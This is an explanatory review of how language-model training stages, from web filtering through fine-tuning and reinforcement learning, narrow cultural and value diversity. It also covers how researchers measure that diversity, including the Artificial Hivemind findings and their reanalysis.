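# How language models lose cultural and value diversity across their training stages

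## The training stages and what can be lost in them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Training happens in stages, and each stage can change how many cultures, values and viewpoints appear in the finished model's answers. Homogenisation is a fall in the number of distinct ideas, views or cultural references that models produce. Plurality is the presence of several reasonable perspectives in a model's answers, either by default or when a user asks for them.

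### From web pages to an assistant

Most companies that build strong models keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of its Olmo 3 family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Anyone can therefore follow these models from raw text to finished assistant. Other recipes differ in details such as how many languages they include, but the order of the stages is much the same.

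Collection and filtering come first. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software removed spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, or 9.7 billion after duplicates were deleted. The team then sorted the pages by topic and by a quality score. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and used them to work out which mixture should do best on benchmark tasks. The chosen mixture gave science, mathematics and software far more weight than they have on the web. The resulting dataset contains 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). About three quarters of it is web pages, and most of the rest is academic papers and code.

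In pretraining, the training program runs the model on this text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. After a question it may write an answer, a second question or the rest of a forum thread, because all of these follow questions on the web. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that this kind of training encourages a model to give each answer about as often as it occurs in the text. If seven in ten replies about ageing parents recommend moving in together, a base model should learn to recommend it about seven times in ten. However, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as only somewhat aligned with the opinions in their data. The people who write on the web are also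 not representative of the world's population, 37% of which has little or no internet access, according to Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*.

Many developers now add a late training phase on selected text, called midtraining. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes general text with more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and instructions. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. The team labels more than half of them synthetic, which mostly means that other models wrote or rewrote the text, including mathematics problems, quiz questions made from Reddit threads, and worked chains of reasoning. Developers usually count midtraining as part of making the base model, so a comparison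 between a "base" model and its assistant can miss any narrowing that midtraining caused.

Post-training covers the remaining stages and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples. Real users wrote many of the chat requests, but other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers. The trained model replies in a consistent format and tone, and it also adopts whatever positions the example answers took.

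The next stage uses preference data, records showing which of two answers a person or a model judged better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these records to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Preference optimisation then makes high-scoring answers more probable. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs of answers without a reward model. Olmo 3 Think uses DPO with pairs that nobody judged. For each of 200,000 requests, the team took one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model of the same family, and treated the strong model's answer as the better one. The aim was to improve reasoning, but if the strong model's answers also express some view on family life more often than the weak model's do, the pairs mark that view as preferred too.

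The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Olmo 3 Think was trained on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Chat has no answer key, so another model scores the responses. The team also left out the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting version.

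*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) traces a chatbot's default persona to a sequence of design choices, only some of which are training choices. Others are written statements of the character that a company wants, system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and decisions about what to display. Any of these choices may contribute to a narrow default in a commercial chatbot.

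### Culture and value

Much of the research on culture in language models starts from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who defined culture as "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group of people apart from another. The definition is convenient because it suggests that a questionnaire can measure culture. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025) objects that culture is dynamic and exists in relations between people, so no list of symbols or thought patterns captures it.

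AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 tests of cultural ability and found that they treat culture in four ways: as knowledge, preference, dynamics or bias. Knowledge means facts and traditions, such as foods and holidays. Preference means shared moral, social or political attitudes, which researchers usually take from surveys. Dynamics means what people do in a particular situation, such as how they greet a stranger or refuse an invitation without giving offence. Bias concerns stereotypes about groups. Most of the prominent tests measure knowledge and preference, which are the easiest to score.

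*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) applied the same four headings to training data. It put a traveller's question about how to approach Americans under dynamics, a British user's regret over Brexit under preference, and a question about which of two named women at a courthouse abstains from drugs under bias. The headings are useful but imprecise. When three people tagged the same texts, their agreement on culture ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on geographical location was mostly above 0.7.

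In this literature, a value is something that a person or group considers good, right or important. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024) groups values with knowledge as non-material parts of a way of life, and separates them from language and social relations. Values and culture overlap but are not the same. For example, two sisters who grew up in the same house can disagree about whether their mother should move in.

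Nationality is also an imperfect stand-in for culture, because countries contain many ethnic and religious groups, migrants carry customs across borders, and people within any group disagree. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite a benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. They also criticise taking a majority vote among annotators as the "correct" norm, which treats the minority's view as an error. Language is no better as a stand-in. Another benchmark uses Arabic to identify "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere, while Olmo's English-only filter lets through a good deal of text written in Lagos or Mumbai. Most of the evidence on homogenisation still uses either nationality or language, because surveys are sorted by country and web text by language. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep nationality as one layer among several.

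### Three different losses

People who complain that a model is culturally narrow conflate three faults with different causes. The question of whether an adult child should live with ageing parents shows how these faults differ.

Suppose that in some community the youngest son must care for his aging parents and gets the house in return. People there seldom write about this online, or they write about it in a language that the filter removes. A model trained on the remaining text may produce detailed answers about care homes and favorable descriptions of extended families, but it cannot explain what the older brothers owe. Sahu and colleagues argue that much work on cultural alignment overlooks this kind of missing content, since prompting a model to "answer as a local" assumes that the model has the relevant knowledge. Later training could in principle supply what pretraining lacked, though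 they find that explicitly cultural material gets scarcer after pretraining. Users can always describe the custom in the prompt, but they get little help with it if they have to explain it first.

Suppose instead that the pretraining text did contain long arguments on every side, and a user asks the question without mentioning family, faith or country. A base model's replies would vary from one attempt to the next, but an assistant might say nearly every time that adults need their independence and that the user should set boundaries and look for a flat nearby. This is default collapse, the concentration of answers on one perspective when the prompt specifies none. The other views are still in the model, and a different prompt may bring them out, so default collapse most harms users who do not know that there is another view to request.

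The remaining fault, poor steerability, shows up only when a user asks for a particular perspective. Suppose a user writes, "In my family, caring for parents at home is a plain duty. Advise me on those terms." A steerable model reasons from that premise and addresses the hard questions, such as whose job should come second or what a brother abroad should pay. A less steerable model adds a respectful sentence about tradition and then gives the same advice it would have given anyway, or it produces a caricature of the dutiful child.

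*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that post-training can damage steerability without reducing knowledge. It compared base models with their post-trained versions in three model families. In a typical task, the model saw several of one person's answers and had to predict the next. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, even though the post-trained models were given the best of three prompt formats. On ordinary capability tests run the same way, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suspect that post-training leaves models with expectations too strong for a few examples to shift, but they did not test this. Their tasks also measure steering by example, which differs somewhat from steering by a stated premise like the one above.

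It is hard to tell from a single bad answer whether a model lacks cultural knowledge or fails to apply it. Mihalcea and colleagues imagine a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, on the grounds that he played a significant role in the country's history. The training text may have held mostly outsiders' accounts of Romania, or the model may have had ample material on how Romanians regard Ceaușescu and failed to apply it. Mihalcea and colleagues call distortion from pretraining data "knowledge bias" and distortion added by later stages "alignment bias". New data can correct knowledge bias, while changes to post-training, or just a better prompt, may be enough to correct alignment bias.

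### Three meanings of pluralism

It is not obvious what the opposite of homogenisation should look like in a single model. Sorensen and colleagues' *Roadmap* distinguishes three things that "pluralistic" could mean, and the field has largely kept its terms.

An Overton-pluralistic model shows the whole range of reasonable answers, in a single reply if necessary. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about ageing parents, the model would describe living together, living nearby, sharing the care among siblings and paying for care, with the reasons people give for each. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if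 the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds accept it. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they include a fringe claim, the model creates false balance by presenting it as one side of a debate.

A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts the perspective a user requests, as in the family duty example. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, since few would want a model that argues for racial hatred on demand. If the user gives only a broad label, such as "answer as an Indian", the model may reduce more than a billion people to one stereotype.

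Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer about as often as a given population would. If 60% of that population would say that the child should move in, the model should say so in about 60% of its replies. This is useful to a researcher simulating a survey, but much less useful to a worried daughter, who would get one view or another at random. A model that copies a population also copies its harmful opinions in proportion, and nobody can say which population an assistant with users everywhere should copy.

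The three kinds of pluralism can conflict. A model that answers every question with a balanced summary of opinions does well as an Overton model but badly as a distributional one, because few people answer that way. So a claim that a training stage "reduces pluralism" needs to specify which kind. The first evidence in the *Roadmap* concerned only the distributional kind. On multiple-choice surveys, nearly all the base models came closer to the human distribution of answers than their post-trained versions did.

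### Narrowing that developers intend

Post-training is meant to remove some of a base model's range. That range includes false statements, insults and replies that turn into advertising, and an assistant should produce fewer of these. Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data include about 90,000 safety examples for that reason.

A fall in variety between a base model and an assistant therefore proves little. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, go further and argue that quality control and the merging of information explain most of the apparent drop. In their analysis, alignment suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful text and shifts the model towards longer replies, each covering what the base model spread over several. On the question about ageing parents, ten short, one-sided replies would be replaced by one long reply that mentions most of the same options. This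 is plausible, and anyone who measures diversity only by comparing replies with each other will mistake it for a loss. But the explanation does not rule out a loss of diversity when the long reply mentions four options and recommends the same one every time.

The line between quality control and the selection of values is also not always clear. When Ettinger and colleagues cleaned their fine-tuning examples, they removed unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition and answers that failed automatic checks. In the same round of filtering, they removed examples with too many Chinese characters and examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". Those values presumably came from the Chinese models that wrote many of the answers, and a developer in Seattle has understandable reasons not to pass them on. But unlike an unfinished proof, a political value is not a defect for readers everywhere.

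## How diversity and cultural fit are measured

Researchers usually study a model's variety by sending it the same prompt many times and comparing the replies. They disagree about what should count as a difference. Two replies can give the same advice in almost entirely different words, or contradict each other while differing by only a few words, so the same model can look varied on one measure and repetitive on another. Cultural fit, by contrast, is how closely a model's answers resemble those of some group of people. A model that always gives the same answer may fit a group very well if most of the group agrees.

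### Words, meanings and contradictions

The simplest measure counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens across all the replies to a prompt. Longer replies contain more distinct sequences by chance, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) divides the count by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce. If the replies contain T sequences, U of them distinct, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)).

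This measure doesn't detect when texts say much the same thing in different words. When Karouzos and colleagues asked Olmo 3 models for stories, the score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Olmo 3 Think, even though the Think model's stories were much closer to each other in meaning than the base model's.

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get arrows pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance is 1 minus the average cosine over every pair of replies. For the Olmo stories, this distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

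Embeddings capture a text's topic much better than its claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with the statement that he is not, and found a cosine similarity of 0.94. The similarity was 0.805 when the second statement instead called him the father of quantum theory. An embedding-based measure would therefore probably count "move in with your parents" and "don't move in with your parents" as near-duplicates, even though they are opposite answers.

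The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of different replies. The researcher puts the cosines for K replies in a K-by-K table, divides each entry by K, and computes the table's eigenvalues, which show how the variation is divided among independent directions. The score is 1 if all the replies are identical and K if they are all unrelated. It is easier to interpret than an average distance, but any flaw in the embeddings also affects it. Karouzos and colleagues note that agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

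Contradiction scores address cases where two replies differ only by a "not". They use a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of replies, the researcher subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, then averages over all pairs and subtracts that average from 1. A score near 0 means the replies imply one another, a score near 1 means they are logically unconnected, and a higher score means they contradict each other on balance.

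Different advice is not always contradictory. "Find a flat near your parents" and "look into paid care" are compatible, so the score treats them as unconnected, as it would two remarks on different subjects. Contradictions can also come from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped Olmo 3 Think from writing out its reasoning, its contradiction score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.70 to 0.87, which they attributed to a wider range of wrong answers. On a set of conversations about contested values, the same model's replies contradicted each other on balance, and the researchers could not determine whether the replies expressed several positions or were incoherent.

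### An effective number of views

A person, or another model, can also sort the replies by the view they express. Suppose a model answers the question about ageing parents sixteen times. Eight replies recommend moving in together, four recommend living nearby and four recommend paid care. A plain count gives three views, but that would be true of a 14/1/1 split as well. The usual remedy is to compute the entropy of the shares, −Σ p ln p, and then take its exponential:

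- Split 8/4/4: the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.347 = 1.040, and exp(1.040) = 2.83.
- Split 15/1: the shares are 0.9375 and 0.0625. The entropy is 0.061 + 0.173 = 0.234, and exp(0.234) = 1.26.

The first model behaves as if it had 2.83 equally common views, and the second as if it had 1.26. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity and call it Hill-Shannon diversity. Unlike raw entropy, this measure can be compared by ratio, so a score twice as high means effectively twice as many views.

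The result still depends on how the reader groups the replies. A reader who counts living nearby and paid care as "live apart" gets an 8/8 split and a score of exactly 2.

Embeddings can understate the diversity of views in the same sixteen replies, because replies to one prompt share a topic and a style. The Vendi score would equal the effective number of views if replies with the same view were identical and different views had a cosine of 0. A cosine of 0.7 between different views is more realistic, as the evidence below on time metaphors and other prompts suggests, and it would lower the score.

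| Split of 16 replies | Effective number of views | Vendi score, cosine 0 between views | Vendi score, cosine 0.7 between views | Mean pairwise distance, cosine 0.7 between views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/4/4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.83 | 0.200 |
| 15/1 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.038 |

An average distance also hides how the answers vary. Sixteen mild rewordings of a single view, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96 between any two, would also score 0.038, even though they would never give a user the dissenting answer that occasionally appears in the other case.

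### Comparing a model with a population

Researchers usually rely on opinion surveys to test whether a model resembles a population. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about family, religion, politics and work since 1981. Durmus and colleagues (2023) combined questions from it with questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys to make GlobalOpinionQA, a multiple-choice test that includes real respondents' answers, sorted by country. Researchers measure how far the model's probabilities for the options are from the shares of respondents who chose them.

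GlobalOpinionQA uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the distributions of a model's and a country's answers with their average and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose 60% of a country's respondents say that adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and a model says so 95% of the time. The distance is 0.37, but it is also 0.37 for a model that says so only 18% of the time. The distance alone therefore does not show whether a model exaggerates the majority view or sides with the minority.

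Survey distance measures how a model answers a questionnaire, but a model that selects "agree" on filial duty may still advise a worried daughter to set boundaries with her parents. Comparisons with national averages are also limited because nationality is an imperfect proxy for culture. Finally, survey distance measures default answers, so it is poor evidence about steerability unless researchers also test prompts that name a perspective.

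### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and each other rests on embedding similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended English questions that people had asked chatbots, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan, and used 100 of them as a test set. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in the main text. Each model answered each question 50 times, with sampling settings that allow considerable randomness.

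The replies were very similar. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average cosine similarity between its replies exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 71% to 82%. Models from different companies sometimes returned exactly the same text. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 replies to a prompt and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight different models. If each model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model.

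Jiang and colleagues' leading example was a request for a metaphor about time. They saw "just two primary clusters" on a two-dimensional plot of the replies, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined these results using two sets of replies. The first contained 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original models, which Jiang's team had shared. The second contained 9,000 new metaphors about twelve topics from 15 mostly newer models.

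Their main objection is to the comparison that made 0.8 look high. Jiang and colleagues had compared replies to the same prompt with replies to different prompts, which have a typical cosine of about 0.11. Replies to different prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an essay on doubling the oxygen in the air, are bound to be far apart, so any writer who stays on topic, human or not, would score above that baseline.

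Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs either by clustering the embeddings or by having a language model name each reply's core idea. The median cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Despite their different ideas, 32% of the pairs identified by clustering and 20% of those the model identified passed the 0.8 threshold.

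Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from the replies answering the same question. In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. If the two samples are comparable, these rates give a rough minimum for how often replies share an idea. If every pair with the same idea passes the threshold, and 20% to 32% of the other pairs do, then between 43% and 52% of all pairs must share an idea to reach 61.2% overall. If some same-idea pairs fall short of 0.8, the proportion must be higher.

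Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same prompts, so it is unknown whether people would show less agreement. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a model that repeatedly writes "time is a river" may be reproducing that habit faithfully or exaggerating it. Model replies alone are not enough to determine which. The finding about eight models also lacks a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were completely interchangeable, the 50 replies would come from about 22 of the 25. Eight lies between the two extremes, but nobody has worked out what number a group of truly different writers would produce.

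Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the description of two clusters. A language model read each reply and recorded what the reply compared time to. In the new sample, 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, and another 33 comparisons were rarer. (The figures total more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors.) In the original models' replies, the river's share was even higher, at 90.2%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The replies therefore had one dominant metaphor and many less common ones. The choice of time as a topic also favoured the original argument, because individual models repeated themselves more on time than on any of the other eleven topics in the new sample.

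The effective number of comparisons in the new sample was 6.23, but that figure includes 132 replies that offered the user several metaphors, all from just five of the 15 models. Among the 617 replies that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number fell to 1.86. The lower figure is the better measure of what models choose when they have to pick one metaphor, but a measure of Overton pluralism should include the replies with several, since they do show the user alternatives.

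In the October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang's team now describes a cluster on "time is a river" and "a secondary one" on "time is a weaver". This is closer to the recount, although the discussion of limitations still refers to a river/weaver "dichotomy". The original paper also concluded that more general solutions were needed "at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues object that this conclusion rested on the failure of one sampling method, and that rewording the prompt alone changes the scores. The revised paper does not settle on a cause of the repetition, and lists pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possible causes.

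The 15 mostly newer models repeated themselves about as much as those in the first study, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805, so there is no sign on this measure that the next generation of models fixed the problem. The original evidence establishes that models concentrate heavily on a few answers to some prompts, but not that they do so more than people do, which would have to be true to justify the fear of a narrowing human culture.

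### Counting claims about the world

Wright and colleagues measure epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a set of replies, by counting the claims rather than averaging embeddings. They tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and August 2025, on 155 topics. Thirty topics are general, such as marriage and nuclear weapons, and 125 are people and events from twelve countries, such as the Falklands War and K-pop. For every topic, the researchers used the same 200 prompt wordings, adapted from real requests such as "write me an essay about...".

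This produced 1.7 million replies. A language model split them, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million separate claims. A second program grouped claims that imply each other in both directions, so the groups include paraphrases but not denials. The researchers computed the effective number of claims per topic as exp(entropy). The groups were reasonably good, scoring 4.17 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.48 for groups made from embeddings alone. But the program left out about 14% of the claims that belonged in an existing group, and each missed claim makes the replies look slightly more varied than they are.

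A few thousand claims may capture nearly the whole range of a repetitive model but miss many of a varied model's rare claims. Wright and colleagues corrected for this with a method from ecology. The share of claims that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next claim will be new. If 200 out of 1,000 claims appear once, the sample covers about 80% of what the model would say. They estimated this coverage for every model and cut the more complete samples down to match the least complete one.

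Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen. The effective number of different claims in GPT-5's replies was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. This is evidence against the view that models are steadily becoming more alike. But every model was less diverse than a simple baseline, the top 40 Google results for the name of the topic. The web pages averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples.

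Search was thus at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reported instead that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% *less* varied than Google, but GPT-5's figure of 2,621 is only 15.7% below search's 3,110. The comparison also covers what many users see in total, since hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on K-pop or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways.

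Some of the disagreement with the Hivemind results comes from how diversity was measured. When Wright and colleagues rescored the model replies they had collected by average embedding similarity, as Jiang's team had done, most of the improvement in diversity over time disappeared, and so did the differences between small and large models. An embedding of a whole essay on the Berlin Wall reflects the topic much more strongly than it reflects three facts that one essay contains and another omits. The two studies also gave models different tasks, and a model could supply more and more facts about the Berlin Wall but still compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor.

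A weakness of the claim count is that it includes false claims. In the study, smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so settle on the same statements. But small models also tend to get more facts wrong, and each new error adds a claim. The researchers acknowledge that diversity should be read alongside accuracy. Without a check on accuracy, one can't tell how much of the small models' extra diversity comes from errors. The rise in diversity over time is less open to this objection, since newer models are generally more accurate, though some of the rise may come from longer and more detailed replies.

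Giving models search results raised the average number of effective claims from about 940 to almost 1,600. The gain was largest for general topics and for those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. It was also larger where the search results were more varied. The researchers ran the searches from the United States, which probably explains part of the pattern.

For eight countries, the study also compared the models' claims with the English Wikipedia and the Wikipedia in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly more in five countries, and there was no significant difference in the other three. This shows that an English speaker who asks about the Gwangju uprising is likely to get the account that English speakers already have. All the prompts were in English, so the study did not test what a Korean user would get by asking in Korean.

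A model can present varied facts but only one interpretation of them. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "epistemic diversity" more broadly, to include the explanations and lines of reasoning that a model offers, and argues that correct answers can narrow a user's access to knowledge if they are always framed the same way. For example, two essays on the French Revolution might contain the same facts but present it as a story of liberation or of terror. Counting claims would capture only the interpretations that the essays state outright.

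### What a sound measurement needs

Researchers first need a baseline, and the right one depends on the question. To find out what training did to a model, they can naturally compare it with the same model before that training, using the same prompts, number of replies and sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, sampled every Olmo model at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words), although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature keeps the comparison fair, but it probably makes the base model look less varied than it is in ordinary use.

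Testing whether a model reproduces the range of its sources requires access to those sources. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compare outputs with the available training data for a task, and give the example of a model that writes only positive reviews of books that readers were divided about. Claims about human culture have to be tested against responses from people, which can be hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which they paid people online to answer three of the prompts, but had to discard it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

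Thresholds also need checking against human judgments. Schaeffer and colleagues propose asking human raters which replies express the same idea and testing which automatic measure best matches their answers. They cite a similar test by Tevet and Berant, in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of differences in content but still did worse than human raters. No one has repeated the test with current embedding models and real users' questions.

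A diversity measurement also needs to control for quality, because nonsensical replies can raise the score. This is fairly easy in mathematics and coding, where Karouzos and colleagues recompute diversity among only the correct answers. A question about ageing parents has no answer key, so the best substitute is to have people from several backgrounds mark which replies a sensible person could give, without settling their disagreements by majority vote, and to report the diversity among the marked replies.

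Finally, a claim about cultural or value diversity should name the population whose views it concerns. Karouzos and colleagues concede that their measures show when a model's replies cluster but not which perspectives have been lost. Suppose a base model's sixteen replies split 8/4/4 among moving in with one's parents, living nearby and paid care, and the finished assistant's split 8/4/4 among living nearby, paid care and a retirement village. Both splits have an effective number of 2.83. Only a comparison with a particular group of families would show that the assistant has dropped the answer most of those families would give first.

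## Pretraining: which texts are collected and which are filtered out

Suppose a woman in Ulaanbaatar writes a blog post, mostly in English with some Mongolian, explaining why her husband, as the youngest son, got the family home and now looks after his mother. If Common Crawl copies the page, it still has to pass a series of filters like Olmo 3's before any model trains on it. These filters usually check language, repetition, format and apparent quality, not opinions about family life, but all four of those traits vary with who wrote a page and where.

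### Language

For an English-only corpus, developers use software to estimate how likely each page is to be in English, and discard the pages that score too low. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested how such filtering affects different people's writing in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and countries where they could. They then ran ten filters, four for language and six for quality, on another page from each site. For filters that give a score, they removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and looked at whose pages these were.

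One language filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia, which includes Mongolia, as one from Northern Europe. This was partly because many East Asian sites belonged to companies listing equipment, and such pages score low wherever they come from. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language filters after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Names of people, products and places made some English text look foreign. Other pages scored low because they were bilingual and the software gives each page a single score. The blog from Ulaanbaatar contains both such names and text in two languages.

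Software that sorts a multilingual corpus by language can mislabel a page. One of the most common errors in web corpora is mistaking a smaller language for its larger relative. *CHALIS* (2026) cites "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. *What Language is This?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, and with Syrian and Lebanese Arabic.

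Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, worked with more than 80 annotators to label web text in 109 language varieties. They found that existing tests overstate the accuracy of language identification software for many of these varieties. For most small languages, the text available to train such software is mainly religious, and the paper cites evidence that this makes one identifier, GlotLID, select too much religious text from the web. A small language's corpus may therefore contain far more scripture than its speakers' websites do. Annotators disagreed on only 3.2% of the lines that more than one of them labeled, but over half of those disagreements were about which variety of Arabic a line was in.

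### Duplicates, blocked sites and rules

Removing duplicates probably helps diversity on balance, because websites most often copy adverts, news agency stories and standard notices. Lucy and colleagues did not test this step.

Some developers also block whole websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports blocking Russian state-controlled media because of their propaganda, and then finding more anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining text. This block and the Olmo team's removal of "Chinese political values" are open decisions about viewpoints, while most other filters affect viewpoints only as a side effect.

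Developers next apply simple rules. A widely used set, first written for DeepMind's Gopher model, removes pages that are too short, too repetitive, too full of symbols or lacking common words such as "the" and "that". In Lucy and colleagues' test, these rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites but only 19% from legal ones, probably because fashion sites rely on pictures. The rules also removed more of organisations' pages (28.3%) than individuals' (25.9%), although the researchers had expected professionally edited pages to do better than personal ones. Removal rates varied modestly by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

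Filtering rules written for English can wrongly remove more text in other languages. Thai sentences don't normally end in a full stop, so a rule that lines must end in punctuation would remove many ordinary Thai pages. *FineWeb2* (2025) therefore adjusted the limits on punctuation and word length for each language, but kept others, such as a minimum of 50 words, the same for all.

### Resemblance to a chosen corpus

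Rules can't assess what a page is about, so many developers add a classifier. In 2020, OpenAI trained one for GPT-3 to tell Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit apart from ordinary web pages, then favoured pages that resembled the first group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The writers are all students, but their schools differ in wealth and location.

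Articles from richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each factor had a small effect. With the others held constant, schools in a wholly rural county scored about 7 percentage points below those in a wholly urban one, and a doubling of local home values added 1 point. Together the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The scores also had little to do with accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

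Lucy and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on different reference texts. A classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages ranked 43% of pages by game developers in its top tenth, while one trained on Wikipedia ranked about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" in its bottom tenth. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but a country's GDP made no significant difference. Topic affected the quality scores more than region did. Filtering by these scores is therefore more likely to remove the post from Ulaanbaatar because it is a personal story about a family than because it is Mongolian. Losing such posts matters for values because people argue about what they owe their parents much more in blogs and forums than in encyclopaedias.

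### Asking a model to grade pages

Newer pipelines use a language model to grade pages. For the FineWeb-Edu corpus, a Llama model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers then trained a small classifier to predict these grades, because running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. Developers commonly keep only the pages that score at least 3.

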